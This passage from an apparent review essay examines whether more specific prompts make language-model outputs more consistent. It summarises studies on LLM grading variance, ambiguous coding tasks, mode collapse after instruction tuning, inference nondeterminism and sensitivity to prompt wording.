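Sunkavalli also shows what such an analysis looks like on a large scale. Twelve models scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000 and at a temperature of 0.7. Because every model graded every essay the same number of times, the variance of the scores divides neatly by source:

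| Source of variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 56.7% |
| Some models being stricter overall | 16.7% |
| Models disagreeing about particular essays | 14.3% |
| Repetition by the same model | 7.8% |
| Differences between essay topics | 3.5% |
| Models being stricter on particular topics | 1.0% |

The repetition component corresponds to a standard deviation of about 43 points, roughly one step on one of the exam's five criteria. When Sunkavalli set the temperature to zero, between 38% and 100% of the repetition variance disappeared, depending on the model, so the missing temperature in Kumar's report matters. The report also omits the model version, which matters because moving from one Claude Sonnet release to the next lowered the average score by 133 points.

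### Studies that change the rubric

Few studies vary how much guidance a model grader receives, and most of those measure something other than consistency between runs. Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, comes closest to increasing specificity in steps. Four models graded 12,100 essays by English learners with no rubric except a 0-to-5 scale, with a 78-word rubric, or with the original 375-word rubric.

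Yoshida compared the scores with expert ratings, using a kappa that weights disagreements by the square of their size. Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B agreed better with the experts when given either rubric than when given none. The long rubric raised kappa over the short one by less than .01 for Claude and Llama, and not significantly for GPT-4o-mini. Gemini 1.5 Flash graded more generously and agreed less with the experts as the rubric got longer.

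These results concern accuracy, since ChatGPT's grades were compared with experts' grades and not across repeated runs. They do show that a little specificity can achieve nearly as much as a lot, and that one model's response to extra detail may not hold for another. Running the same three prompts ten or twenty times on a few hundred of these essays would test the variance prediction far better than adding a model solution.

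Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, measured repeatability for model-written rubrics that check proposed software fixes. They took 100 yes-or-no rubric items written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 written by Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, and had GPT-5 apply each item five times to the same fix. They called an item "flaky" if the five answers were not all the same. They found that 2% of Sonnet's items were flaky, compared with 9% of Qwen's.

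Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the low rates to their instruction that each item should be self-contained and check only one thing, which leaves the grader less to interpret. This explanation matches goal-setting theory and may well be right. But both models received that instruction, so the comparison shows a difference between two rubric writers, not the effect of specificity alone. The comparison is also small. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for two proportions, gives p of about .06, and the items came in groups of five from 20 tasks, so they are less informative than 100 unrelated items would be. An item can also be stable simply because the fix clearly passes or fails it.

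In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier also tried adding worked examples to their grading prompts and, separately, asking the models to reason step by step. Neither change made the models more consistent or brought them closer to human judgements. Like Kumar's model solution, a worked example shows the grader an instance without defining the boundaries between scores.

Changing the rubric can also shift the scores without making them more consistent. When Sunkavalli replaced the five criteria with a single overall score, the average mark changed by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human marks, and the direction depended on the model.

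### Studies that measure stability under one set of instructions

Other studies show how large run-to-run variance is and how much it depends on the model and the task, but they keep the instructions fixed, so they cannot show whether more specific instructions reduce it.

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three openly available models three times on each of several judging tasks. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle more than two sets of ratings. When the models judged whether a summary was faithful to its source article, alpha was .33 for Llama 3.1, .63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and .79 for Qwen3-32B. When they chose the better of two chatbot conversations, alpha fell to .27, .51 and .56. Even Qwen gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of those comparisons. With identical instructions, the choice of model affected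 consistency far more than any of Kumar's prompts did, although the two coefficients are not strictly comparable.

The most consistent grading among these studies used very explicit criteria. Schaus and Ronval (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, had Gemini 3.8 Flash grade 435 handwritten geometry exams from a Belgian university four times. For each of 28 criteria, the model decided only whether the student had met it, and ordinary software added up the points. All four runs agreed on 97.1% of these decisions. The total score out of 40 differed by an average of 0.58 points between two runs, and 49% of students got the same total in all four runs.

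Agreement was lowest, at 88.3% and 91.5%, for criteria in an open-ended proof, where the model had to judge whether a written argument was sufficient. Criteria that checked equations, coordinates or exact values usually reached 96% or more. The theory would predict this pattern, since the proof criteria left more room for interpretation. But they also concerned a harder kind of mathematics, and Schaus and Ronval did not try a vaguer rubric on the same question. They could have used the human graders' brief notes, which a language model had expanded into the explicit criteria. Grading the exams repeatedly with those notes as well would have been close to an ideal test.

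The reported intraclass correlation was .99, meaning that 99% of the variance in scores reflected differences between students rather than between runs. Like kappa, this figure depends on the spread of the scores. The students' totals had a standard deviation of more than 8 points. With the same variation between runs, a group whose true totals had a standard deviation of only 2 points would have produced a correlation of about .86.

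Some researchers now build repetition into grading. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark of AI-written research papers, used OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra to judge every submission four times. A submission passed a rubric item only if at least three of the four judgements were favourable.

### Consistent marks can still be wrong

Kumar compared ChatGPT's scores across runs and, while noting the option, did not compare them with a human grader's, so the measurements don't show whether the scores were right. The conclusion that extra information made ChatGPT "perform worse" therefore goes beyond the data. A model solution might have made the scores less repeatable but more accurate if it helped ChatGPT catch real errors in some runs but not others.

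A model can score consistently but inaccurately. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 chatbot answers from 0 to 100, three times each with the same rubric. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But LLaMA's scores correlated only .275 with the average scores of nine human raters, and Qwen's only .340. The human raters agreed closely with one another, with an average correlation of .967, so disagreement among them doesn't explain the models' low correlations. LLaMA's scores were on average 23 points too high.

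Repeating the grading helps with some errors. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that, on the summary task, a majority vote over three runs was 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points more accurate than a typical single run. They also report that switching off random sampling, which makes the output repeatable, reduced accuracy by at most 0.7 points. That loss was no larger than the ordinary variation between runs, so the safer reading is that switching off sampling makes a model's grades consistent but doesn't make them more accurate.

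A vote or an average across runs cannot remove an error that the model makes every time. In Sunkavalli's Brazilian data, the models' average marks ranged from 30 points above the human marks to 189 points below them. Averaging more runs would only give a more precise estimate of each model's bias. Shifting all of a model's marks by its average difference from human marks, measured on 100 essays, reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 points to 160.

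## Why a vague prompt can already give consistent answers

How much a specific goal can reduce variance by removing ambiguity depends on how much of the variation came from ambiguity to begin with. Suppose that each result X follows from some reading R of the instructions. The law of total variance then splits the variance of the results into two parts:

Var(X) = E[Var(X | R)] + Var(E[X | R])

The total variance in results is the average variance among results that follow the same reading of the instruction, plus the variance between the average results of different readings. A more specific instruction directly affects only the variance between readings.

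In an invented example, the instruction "mark this essay out of five for quality" has two readings. Graders who judge only the ideas give a certain essay 4 on average, and graders who also deduct marks for spelling give it 3. The marks have a variance of 0.10 within each reading. If a fraction p of the marks follow the first reading and the two averages differ by d, the second part of the variance, which is the variance between readings, is p(1 − p)d². The numbers below are also invented.

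| | Within a reading | Between readings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who split evenly | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| A model that takes the first reading in 97% of runs | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| People or model, with an instruction that allows one reading | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Model, if the added text also makes its marking less steady | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |

The specific instruction removes about 70% of the variance among people, but it can reduce the model's variance by only 0.03. If the added text increases the variance among answers that interpret the prompt the same way by more than that, the model becomes less consistent overall. A long rubric could do this by creating new borderline cases between adjacent scores.

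The instruction might still be well worth adding. If the user wanted spelling to count, the model's marks under the vague prompt would be wrong in 97% of runs. Their average squared distance from the intended mark of 3 would be about 1.07, and an instruction that made the model use the intended reading would cut it to 0.10. Nearly all of that gain is in accuracy, so a researcher who measured only the spread of the marks would miss it.

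The example depends on the model having a strong default interpretation, one that it uses for a vague prompt most of the time. Such a default would produce agreement like the mean kappa of .822 for Kumar's vaguest grading prompt, but that experiment did not test how ChatGPT interpreted the instructions.

### Models that settle on one reading

Different readings of a prompt are easier to detect in programming tasks, because researchers can run two programs on the same inputs and compare the results. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B write a program for each task ten times at a temperature of 0.8. One task was to find the maximum value in a list that mixed whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude consistently wrote programs that returned the largest number, whether whole or decimal, while the task's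 tests expected the largest whole number.

Richter and Papadakis counted the tasks for which all ten programs behaved identically and none was correct. With the original descriptions, this happened in 10% to 16% of tasks in MBPP, a set of simple Python problems, depending on the model. The highest rate was 32% in LiveCodeBench, which consists of competition problems, and the rate in HumanEval, a set of short functions, was just over 3%.

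Not all of these figures measure ambiguity. Researchers generally regard the three sets as well specified, so ten identical wrong programs may come from the same mistake rather than the same interpretation of the problem. A shared mistake is most likely in LiveCodeBench, where the problems are hard and deliberately vaguer descriptions left the rate almost unchanged.

The MBPP results are better evidence. When the descriptions were ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, the rate of identical wrong programs rose to between 23% and 55%. Including correct programs, all ten programs behaved the same way on 50% to 73% of these altered tasks.

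Ten runs can give identical results even when the model sometimes follows another reading. If the other readings have a combined probability q, the chance that none of them appears in ten runs is (1 − q)¹⁰. That is 74% when q is 3%, and still 5% when q is 26%. Richter and Papadakis therefore also tried 25 runs. The share of ambiguous MBPP tasks with a single behaviour fell only from 60% to 53% for Claude, but from 73% to 24% for Qwen. Qwen's ten runs often agreed only because less common readings or occasional mistakes had not yet appeared.

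A user therefore cannot infer from consistent answers that a prompt was clear. Richter and Papadakis simulated a system that asked the user a clarifying question only when GPT-4.1-mini's programs disagreed. In 11% to 50% of tasks, depending on the task set, the system produced a wrong program without asking a question.

Models also seem to have strong defaults when they make judgements. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, studied sentences containing "even" or "only", like "Only Mike can bake a cake". They asked 108 people to rate the ability of the person in each sentence from 1 to 5, and put each question to Llama 3.3 70B 20 times at a temperature of 1. People's ratings of the "only" sentences varied somewhat and averaged 4.31, while Llama rated them 5 every time. On a subset of the sentences, Llama's ratings stayed highly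 stable at temperatures from 0 to 2.

Brousse and Radpour conclude that repeated runs vary around one fixed judgement, while people differ in how they interpret the sentence. Their data support this for one model and one simple rating task. However, they compared variance between the model's runs with variance between people, and did not measure how much one person's rating would change on a second attempt, so individual people might be nearly as consistent as Llama.

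The gap also appears in more complex decisions. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) gave several models the tasks from nine published experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order when demand is uncertain. The models often reproduced the average effects found in people, but not the spread of human answers. Adjusting the temperature and other sampling settings brought the distributions closer to the human ones, so the spread was less fixed in these tasks than in Brousse and Radpour's ratings.

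### How training narrows the answers

A model with a strong default puts most of its probability on one answer, and instruction tuning often has this effect. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100 in 200 separate calls, and it answered 42 in 78% of them. They also gave it descriptions of survey respondents and had it answer opinion questions as each person would, 50 times per question. All 50 answers were the same for 57% of the person-question pairs.

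Jang and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning to see where this narrowing comes from. They asked each model to draw answers from a stated distribution, such as a fair coin, and measured the total variation distance between that distribution and the model's actual answers. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the stated and actual probabilities. A perfect match scores 0, and a model that always answers heads for a fair coin scores 0.5.

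| Model | Average distance before tuning | Average distance after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The distance also grew at each stage in the training of OLMo-2, a model whose developers released every stage. It was 0.24 before tuning, 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences between answers, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on answers that software can check. Further training alone does not seem to be the cause, because a version of Qwen2.5 with much more training on material other than instructions had a distance of 0.17, slightly lower than the original's.

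*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) offers two hypotheses for why training reduces the variety of a model's answers. Most instruction-tuning tasks have a single right answer, and reinforcement learning encourages a model to concentrate on whichever answer earns the highest reward. The second effect follows from arithmetic. If one reading of a vague prompt earns an average reward of 0.9 and another earns 0.8, a model that chooses the first with probability p earns 0.8 + 0.1p on average. This is highest when p is 1, so the model earns most by always choosing the first reading, even though the second is nearly as good. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the loss of variety to maximising expected reward.

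Reward can't fully explain why answers narrow, because OLMo-2's answers had narrowed before any reinforcement learning. Mistral's answers narrowed too, and its developers describe training it only on example answers.

Tuning also does not always narrow a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that training on examples can leave answers either less varied or more varied than the target, depending on the model and the data. Even in Jang and colleagues' experiment, the tuned version of Llama came closer than the original to one target, a 70/30 split between two options. Their tasks also explicitly asked for varied answers, so the results show that a tuned model can have a very strong preference, but not that it will have one for every vague instruction.

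GPT-4o could still describe the distributions it failed to produce. When Jang and colleagues asked it to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it chose A in all 200 calls, but it gave the correct shares when asked to write down the distribution. A model may therefore have information about other readings of a prompt that never appear in its repeated answers. Asking it to list the possible readings could reveal an ambiguity that 20 runs with identical answers would not.

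### Ambiguity that does scatter the answers

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, found that clearer descriptions do make a model's runs more alike. They used a language model to write ambiguous versions of 1,304 programming tasks, and people checked about a quarter of them. In one example, items "filtered by" a threshold could be those above or below it. Each model wrote five programs for each description, and Yang and colleagues counted the pairs of programs that gave different results on at least one test. The table shows the results for the tasks based on HumanEval.

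| Model | Pairs that differ, clear description | Pairs that differ, ambiguous description |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 5.7% | 22.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4 | 14.1% | 28.3% |
| Claude 3.5 | 16.8% | 21.2% |
| CodeLlama | 24.0% | 38.6% |

Goal-setting theory predicts this pattern. The evidence is better than that from Kumar's experiment because the descriptions differ in little besides ambiguity. But most pairs still agreed on every test when the description was ambiguous.

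An average like this can be the same even when tasks differ widely. If a task has two readings and a share p of runs take the first, two runs differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% for an even split and 6% for a split of 97 to 3. GPT-4's increase of 14 percentage points could mean that it split evenly on about 28% of the tasks and was consistent on the rest, or that it took a second reading of every task in about 8% of runs.

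Richter and Papadakis's results suggest that tasks differ a lot in how much a vague prompt affects consistency. Vaguer descriptions made Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs 2.79 times as inconsistent on average, yet Claude's ten programs still behaved identically on about 60% to 66% of the altered MBPP tasks. A more specific prompt may therefore help mostly in the minority of cases where the model has no strong default.

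In Yang and colleagues' data, ambiguity did not increase disagreement between models more than it did within one model, even though different models can have different defaults, much as people do. When they compared programs from all five models, the share of differing pairs rose only from 30.6% with clear descriptions to 36.5% with ambiguous ones. The models varied widely in ability, however, so many of the disagreements under clear descriptions probably came from mistakes. All five models also date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may have stronger defaults.

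Asking a model whether a description is ambiguous was not a reliable check. Claude 3.5 flagged nearly all the ambiguous descriptions in several of the tests, but about half of the descriptions it flagged were clear.

### Variation that remains within one reading

Repeated runs can differ even when an instruction allows only one reading, partly because the model's output is sampled randomly. For example, an essay may remain on the border between a 3 and a 4 however well a rubric defines both scores, and the model will then give it a 3 in some runs and a 4 in others.

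Setting the temperature to zero stops the random draws, but it does not guarantee identical answers, because rounding can make the result of a long sum depend on the order in which the computer adds its terms. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. On a computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ equals 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when added to such a large number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) equals 0.1.

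Companies that run language models process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The software may add numbers in a different order for a different batch size, which changes the rounding and slightly alters the token scores. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this is the main reason online services give varying answers at a temperature of zero. The lab points out that the usual calculations give identical results when the whole batch is the same, which counts against the more common explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. Rounding differences can also shift token probabilities at higher temperatures, according to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026).

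At a temperature of zero, these tiny changes matter only when the two leading tokens are almost tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measured how often the leading token changes in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. With a common 16-bit number format, processing text in a batch of 32 instead of alone changed the leading token at 320 of 32,640 positions, or about 1%. At that rate, an 80-token answer would have a slightly more than 50% chance of containing at least one change. In the paper's test on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 53.8% of answers were not identical at the two batch sizes.

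Engineers can remove this variation. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that no tokens changed with 32-bit numbers, which took roughly twice the memory and computation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program that runs language models. In 50 trials of one prompt, the normal mode produced three or four different outputs and the deterministic mode produced one. A more specific prompt might help a little if it left fewer near-ties between tokens, but it can't control the order in which a server adds numbers.

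Small differences can have larger effects in reasoning models, which write many intermediate steps before answering. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the same problems at a temperature of zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. Under one combination, the model's next word was "know", with a probability of 49.8% against 43.9% for "have". Under another, "have" led by 0.01 percentage points, and the two answers differed from there.

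| Standard deviation of accuracy over the 12 combinations (percentage points) | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning model) | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (ordinary model) | 1.7 | 0.8 |

The reasoning model's accuracy was much less stable than the other model's on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the two models were about equally stable, which suggests that many of the diverging chains of reasoning still reached the same answer. A grader's final mark could likewise be more stable than the explanation that leads to it.

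### Run-to-run variance in ReasonBENCH

Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, measured how much such differences affect scores. They tested ten reasoning strategies on one model, GPT-4.1 Nano, and then tested 12 models with one direct prompt. The strategies included writing out the steps, voting over several answers and searching through partial solutions. There were six tasks, ranging from arithmetic puzzles to sonnets, and 30 runs of each combination. The variance in scores on individual questions divided as follows:

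| Source of variance | Ten strategies, one model | Twelve models, one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Task, question and system, including their combinations | 68.3% | 71.9% |
| Number of tokens used | 5.7% | 0.8% |
| Whole runs that were better or worse overall | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Remainder | 24.8% | 26.7% |

The 1.2% and 0.6% count only differences in a run's overall score, so repeated runs can look almost identical even when their results on individual questions differ. If a model gets question 5 right and question 6 wrong in one run, then does the opposite in the next, its overall score does not change, and the variation falls into the remainder. Since the analysis already accounts for how well each system does on each question, most of the remaining quarter is probably run-to-run variation on individual questions. For a teacher concerned about one student's mark, that figure is more relevant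 than the 1.2%.

Potatmitis and colleagues changed one possible cause of the variation at a time. For three of the strategies on GPT-4.1 Nano, scores varied about as much at a temperature of zero as at 0.7, so random token sampling cannot explain most of that variation, although some strategies also make random choices themselves. Better scoring of partial solutions reduced the variance on the arithmetic puzzles, and the larger of two related models was usually more stable.

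They also rewrote prompts that had left the answer format unclear and improved the software that extracted the answers. Average scores rose for all ten strategies, from .11 to .31 for the simplest, which asks directly for an answer. But the scores did not become more consistent. Potatmitis and colleagues describe the width of the confidence intervals as essentially unchanged, and their rounded figures show slightly wider intervals for eight of the ten strategies. Some widening is natural as scores rise, since scores close to zero have little room to vary. The result resembles the grading example in which the model nearly always takes the wrong reading. If a model usually answers in a format that the software cannot read, clearer instructions raise its score without changing its consistency much.

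Potatmitis and colleagues also tested GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash at different reasoning settings. Higher settings made the models write more tokens, but the researchers found no reliable improvement in scores and no reduction in variance. They used only ten runs per setting in this experiment. At that sample size, one variance has to be about four times the other for a standard test to find a significant difference, so they could easily have missed a moderate gain in consistency.

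## Specific prompts and sensitivity to wording, model version and conversation

A model may interpret a request the same way in nearly every run, yet interpret it differently when another user rewords it. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), two similarly worded prompts asked models to rank the top 20 genes from the same borderline set. Some models returned very different lists for the two prompts, even though each prompt gave highly stable lists from run to run.

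Wording variance is the variance between a model's average results for different wordings of the same task. It adds to run-to-run variance. Suppose five teachers each ask a model, in their own words, to mark the same essay, and the average marks for their prompts over many runs are 6, 6.5, 7, 7.5 and 8. The wording variance is 0.5, which a teacher can't detect by repeating only her own prompt.

Users wording the same request differently is similar to people interpreting the same goal differently in a goal-setting experiment, except that the wording varies instead of the reader. A more specific goal should reduce variance in both cases because it leaves fewer interpretations open. It might help more with a model, since differences in ability limit how alike people's results can become, and a single model has no such differences. The evidence supports the theory's prediction better for changes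 in wording than for repeated runs, although few of the studies change specificity alone.

### How much wording matters

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how much prompt wording affects models that judge other models' answers. They had a model write four paraphrases of each judging prompt, then tested five judge models at a temperature close to zero. When they repeated an identical prompt five times, Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of ratings, was .89. Across the five wordings, the paper's headline figure was .24, while the average in its main table was .40. Ten human annotators who worked from the same paraphrases reached .80, although this also reflects disagreement between people.

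At ordinary temperature settings, wording matters less relative to the variation between repeated runs. At a temperature of 0.7, repeated runs of the same prompt had an agreement of only .39, about as low as the agreement between different wordings at a temperature near zero.

Some of the paraphrases also changed the standard slightly. One prompt asked whether a response was understandable, and its paraphrase asked whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend", which a clumsy but understandable response might fail. Annotators rated how far pairs of prompts required the same task, and the average rating was 76 out of 100. The human judges seem to have ignored these differences more readily than the models did.

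Judgements with concrete criteria were the most consistent across prompt wordings. Kappa was .69 for whether an answer followed from the evidence supplied, .47 for whether it matched a reference answer, and .26 for the overall quality of a dialogue response. Goal-setting theory would predict this order. However, the tasks and scales also differed, and kappa drops when a judge gives nearly every response the same score, so specificity may explain only some of the gap.

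### Ten ways to ask the same question

Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) compared less and more specific prompts in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*. They wrote or collected ten minimal prompts and ten instruction prompts for each of seven datasets. Three datasets involved classifying texts by sentiment, news topic or emotion, and four consisted of multiple-choice questions. The researchers tested five models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, each before and after instruction tuning. They set the temperature to zero, so random sampling did not add to the differences between prompts.

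On the multiple-choice tasks, accuracy had a spread of 20–30% across the minimal prompts and 2–3% across the instruction prompts. Average accuracy was about 3% higher with instructions. Pecher and colleagues do not define "spread", but a tenfold fall in either the standard deviation or the range implies a roughly hundredfold fall in variance. By comparison, vague goals only about doubled the variance in Kuljanin's radar simulation. Instructions also changed consistency much more than average performance, as the theory predicts for specificity.

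The contrast is so large partly because the minimal prompts barely set a goal. One of them was a film review followed by "All in all, the film was". An instruction prompt asked the model to determine the sentiment and answer only "negative" or "positive".

In their main analysis, Pecher and colleagues counted whichever permitted label was more likely to be the next token as the model's answer. After "the film was", a model may give a high probability to "great" or "a" and almost none to either label. With minimal prompts, the label probabilities ranged from about 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻³¹. When probabilities are this small, a slight change of wording can easily change which label is more likely, even though the model would hardly ever write either one. When the researchers let the models write freely, the minimal prompts often did no better than guessing.

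The minimal prompts also varied more than the instruction prompts. For multiple-choice questions, some minimal prompts were requests ("Please answer the following question"), some were the start of a sentence ("Everything points to"), and one was just the question. All ten instruction prompts were requests to choose an option and reply with its letter. This alone would probably have made the results from the minimal prompts more varied. A fairer test of specificity would start from ten vague but complete requests and add the same detail to each.

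Instructions did not always help. On AG News, a set of news articles to sort into four topics, the minimal prompts were more accurate for every model, even the instruction-tuned ones, and Pecher and colleagues suspect that something peculiar to the dataset is the cause. On all three classification datasets, instructions also sometimes lowered accuracy for Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 2 13B, and in several cases they increased the spread. Most of the failures involved models without instruction tuning, which may have handled longer instructions badly.

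Adding two worked examples for each label reduced the remaining sensitivity more reliably than any other change tested, especially in tuned models. Haldar and Hockenmaier found no such benefit in grading, perhaps because a model can learn which labels to use from examples more easily than it can learn the boundaries between scores.

### Technical terms and explicit directives

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as coding, mathematics and creative writing and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each: two paraphrases, two with irrelevant background, two in a different style, two with hedges such as "roughly", and two with typing errors. Qwen-plus answered all 132,000 versions, including the originals, and Grok-4-fast scored the answers from 1 to 100.

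From words that were common in the best and most stable instructions, Xie and colleagues derived two rules for refining a prompt. One was to replace general words with technical ones, and the other was to say explicitly what to do and how to lay out the answer. "Fix the code", for instance, became "debug the implementation based on syntax standards". They compared original and refined prompts on 2,000 samples for each of six kinds of task:

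| Task | Average judge score, original → refined | Standard deviation of judge score | Change in standard deviation of ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 77.2 → 83.2 | 13.0 → 7.7 | −40.7% |
| Logic puzzles | 73.5 → 80.3 | 14.2 → 9.5 | −38.4% |
| Format conversion | 80.8 → 84.7 | 11.8 → 8.4 | −49.7% |
| Mathematics | 75.7 → 78.5 | 13.1 → 10.1 | −37.3% |
| Health | 83.5 → 81.5 | 8.7 → 4.3 | −50.1% |
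| Creative writing | 78.9 → 72.6 | 9.1 → 4.3 | −46.9% |

The paper's abstract reports a 40.7% reduction in "performance variance" for coding, but that figure is the drop in the standard deviation of ROUGE-L, which measures how far the sequence of words in an answer overlaps with that in a reference answer. The standard deviation fell from 3.24 to 1.92 points, so the variance fell by about 65%. ROUGE-L is a weak measure of quality here because it does not test whether a program works, and the average score was only about 17 out of 100. The drop does show that the answers became more alike, and unlike the judge's scores, ROUGE-L does not depend on a model's ratings.

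The judge's scores warrant more caution. Grok saw all eleven answers to an instruction together and was told to use the full scale and give different scores even for subtle differences. Following these directions would have spread out the scores even if all eleven answers were equally good. Each version of the instruction also received only one answer, so the standard deviation combines wording variance with run-to-run variance.

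Xie and colleagues also report a "scaling law", according to which prompts with higher average scores are more stable across versions. Their fitted line is

average score = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation

with an R² of .70, meaning that the line accounts for 70% of the variance in the average scores. Much of this relationship could follow from the scoring scale. Scores between 0 and 100 with an average of m cannot have a standard deviation above √(m(100 − m)), which is 40 points at an average of 80 but only 14 at an average of 98.

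Occasional failures would produce the same pattern further down the scale. If all eleven answers score 90, the average is 90 and the standard deviation is zero. If two of them fail and score 30, the average drops to 79 and the standard deviation rises to 23. No answer can score far enough above 90 to make up for the failures. Easy tasks will also tend to get high, similar scores however the user words them. The line therefore does not show that specific wording causes both quality and stability.

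The refined prompts are a better test because the researchers changed the wording themselves. The "law" failed in two of the six tasks, health questions and creative writing, where the standard deviation halved but the average score also fell. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the added constraints, which narrowed the range of possible answers.

One of their examples shows how greater consistency can leave the user with a worse result. The request "Write a python function to sort a list" produced solutions ranging from Python's built-in method to a slow bubble sort. The refined version specified QuickSort, which made the solutions more similar. But the user had not asked for QuickSort, and the built-in method is usually the better choice.

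### More detailed criteria for model judges

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to changing specificity alone. Item response theory is a method from educational testing that estimates a hidden quantity, such as a student's ability, from answers to test items. Choi and colleagues treated four versions of a grading prompt as the items and the quality of each graded response as the hidden quantity. One version was the original, and the other three respectively had typing errors in five words, three extra line breaks, and synonyms for five words.

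Their consistency measure, C_V, takes several steps to calculate:

1. Estimate the hidden quality of every response from its ratings under all four versions.
2. For each version, group the responses by rating, find the variance of hidden quality within each group, and average those variances.
3. Divide the standard deviation of the four averages by their mean.

A low C_V means that a rating covers an equally wide band of quality under each version, but the same response can still get different ratings. Suppose a judge gives only 2s, 3s and 4s with one wording and raises every rating by exactly one point with another. The groups contain the same responses as before, so the two averages are identical and C_V is zero. A user who wants stable ratings needs a measure of the ratings themselves, such as the agreement that Subasic and colleagues calculated.

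With that limitation, the results mildly favour more detailed criteria. Choi and colleagues replaced one-line definitions of the criteria with short paragraphs for a set of dialogue responses. Under the original prompt, the judge had to decide whether a response was "like something a person would naturally say". The detailed version added that stiff, mechanical or repetitive wording should lower the score. Across the 30 combinations of five criteria and six judges, excluding GPT-4o-mini, C_V fell in 22 and rose in seven, and its average dropped from 0.23 to 0.16.

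Each C_V is based on only four versions, so individual changes mean little. The detailed prompt was also several times longer, but the number of altered words stayed the same, so the edits affected a smaller share of the text. That could make a judge look more stable even if the extra definitions did nothing. Neither prompt was fully specific, because both asked for naturalness on a scale of 1 to 5 in the instructions but 1 to 3 in the answer format.

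### Unstated requirements and new model versions

When a company replaces a model with a newer version, the new model may interpret the same prompt differently, just as a new worker might interpret the same goal differently. If the old model met a requirement by default without the prompt stating it, the new model may not.

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied this using 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, and every requirement appeared equally often across the prompts. Software or a model checked each answer against all 20, and these checks matched human judgement 95.6% of the time.

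Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini often met requirements that the prompt left out. In 41.1% of cases, at least 98% of a model's answers met the unstated requirement. That share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as beginning with a summary, but 22.9% for requirements that applied only in certain situations, such as warning travellers about the weather. Models have strong defaults for the general form of an answer and weaker ones for special cases, so stating the special cases should help more.

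The share of answers that met a requirement also varied more across prompts when the requirement was unstated, with a standard deviation of 8.9%, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. This variation doesn't reflect wording alone, because the prompts differed in which other requirements they contained. For example, a prompt that asks for brevity may make a model drop a weather warning. Some of the difference may also come from a ceiling effect, since the share can't vary much when nearly every answer meets the requirement.

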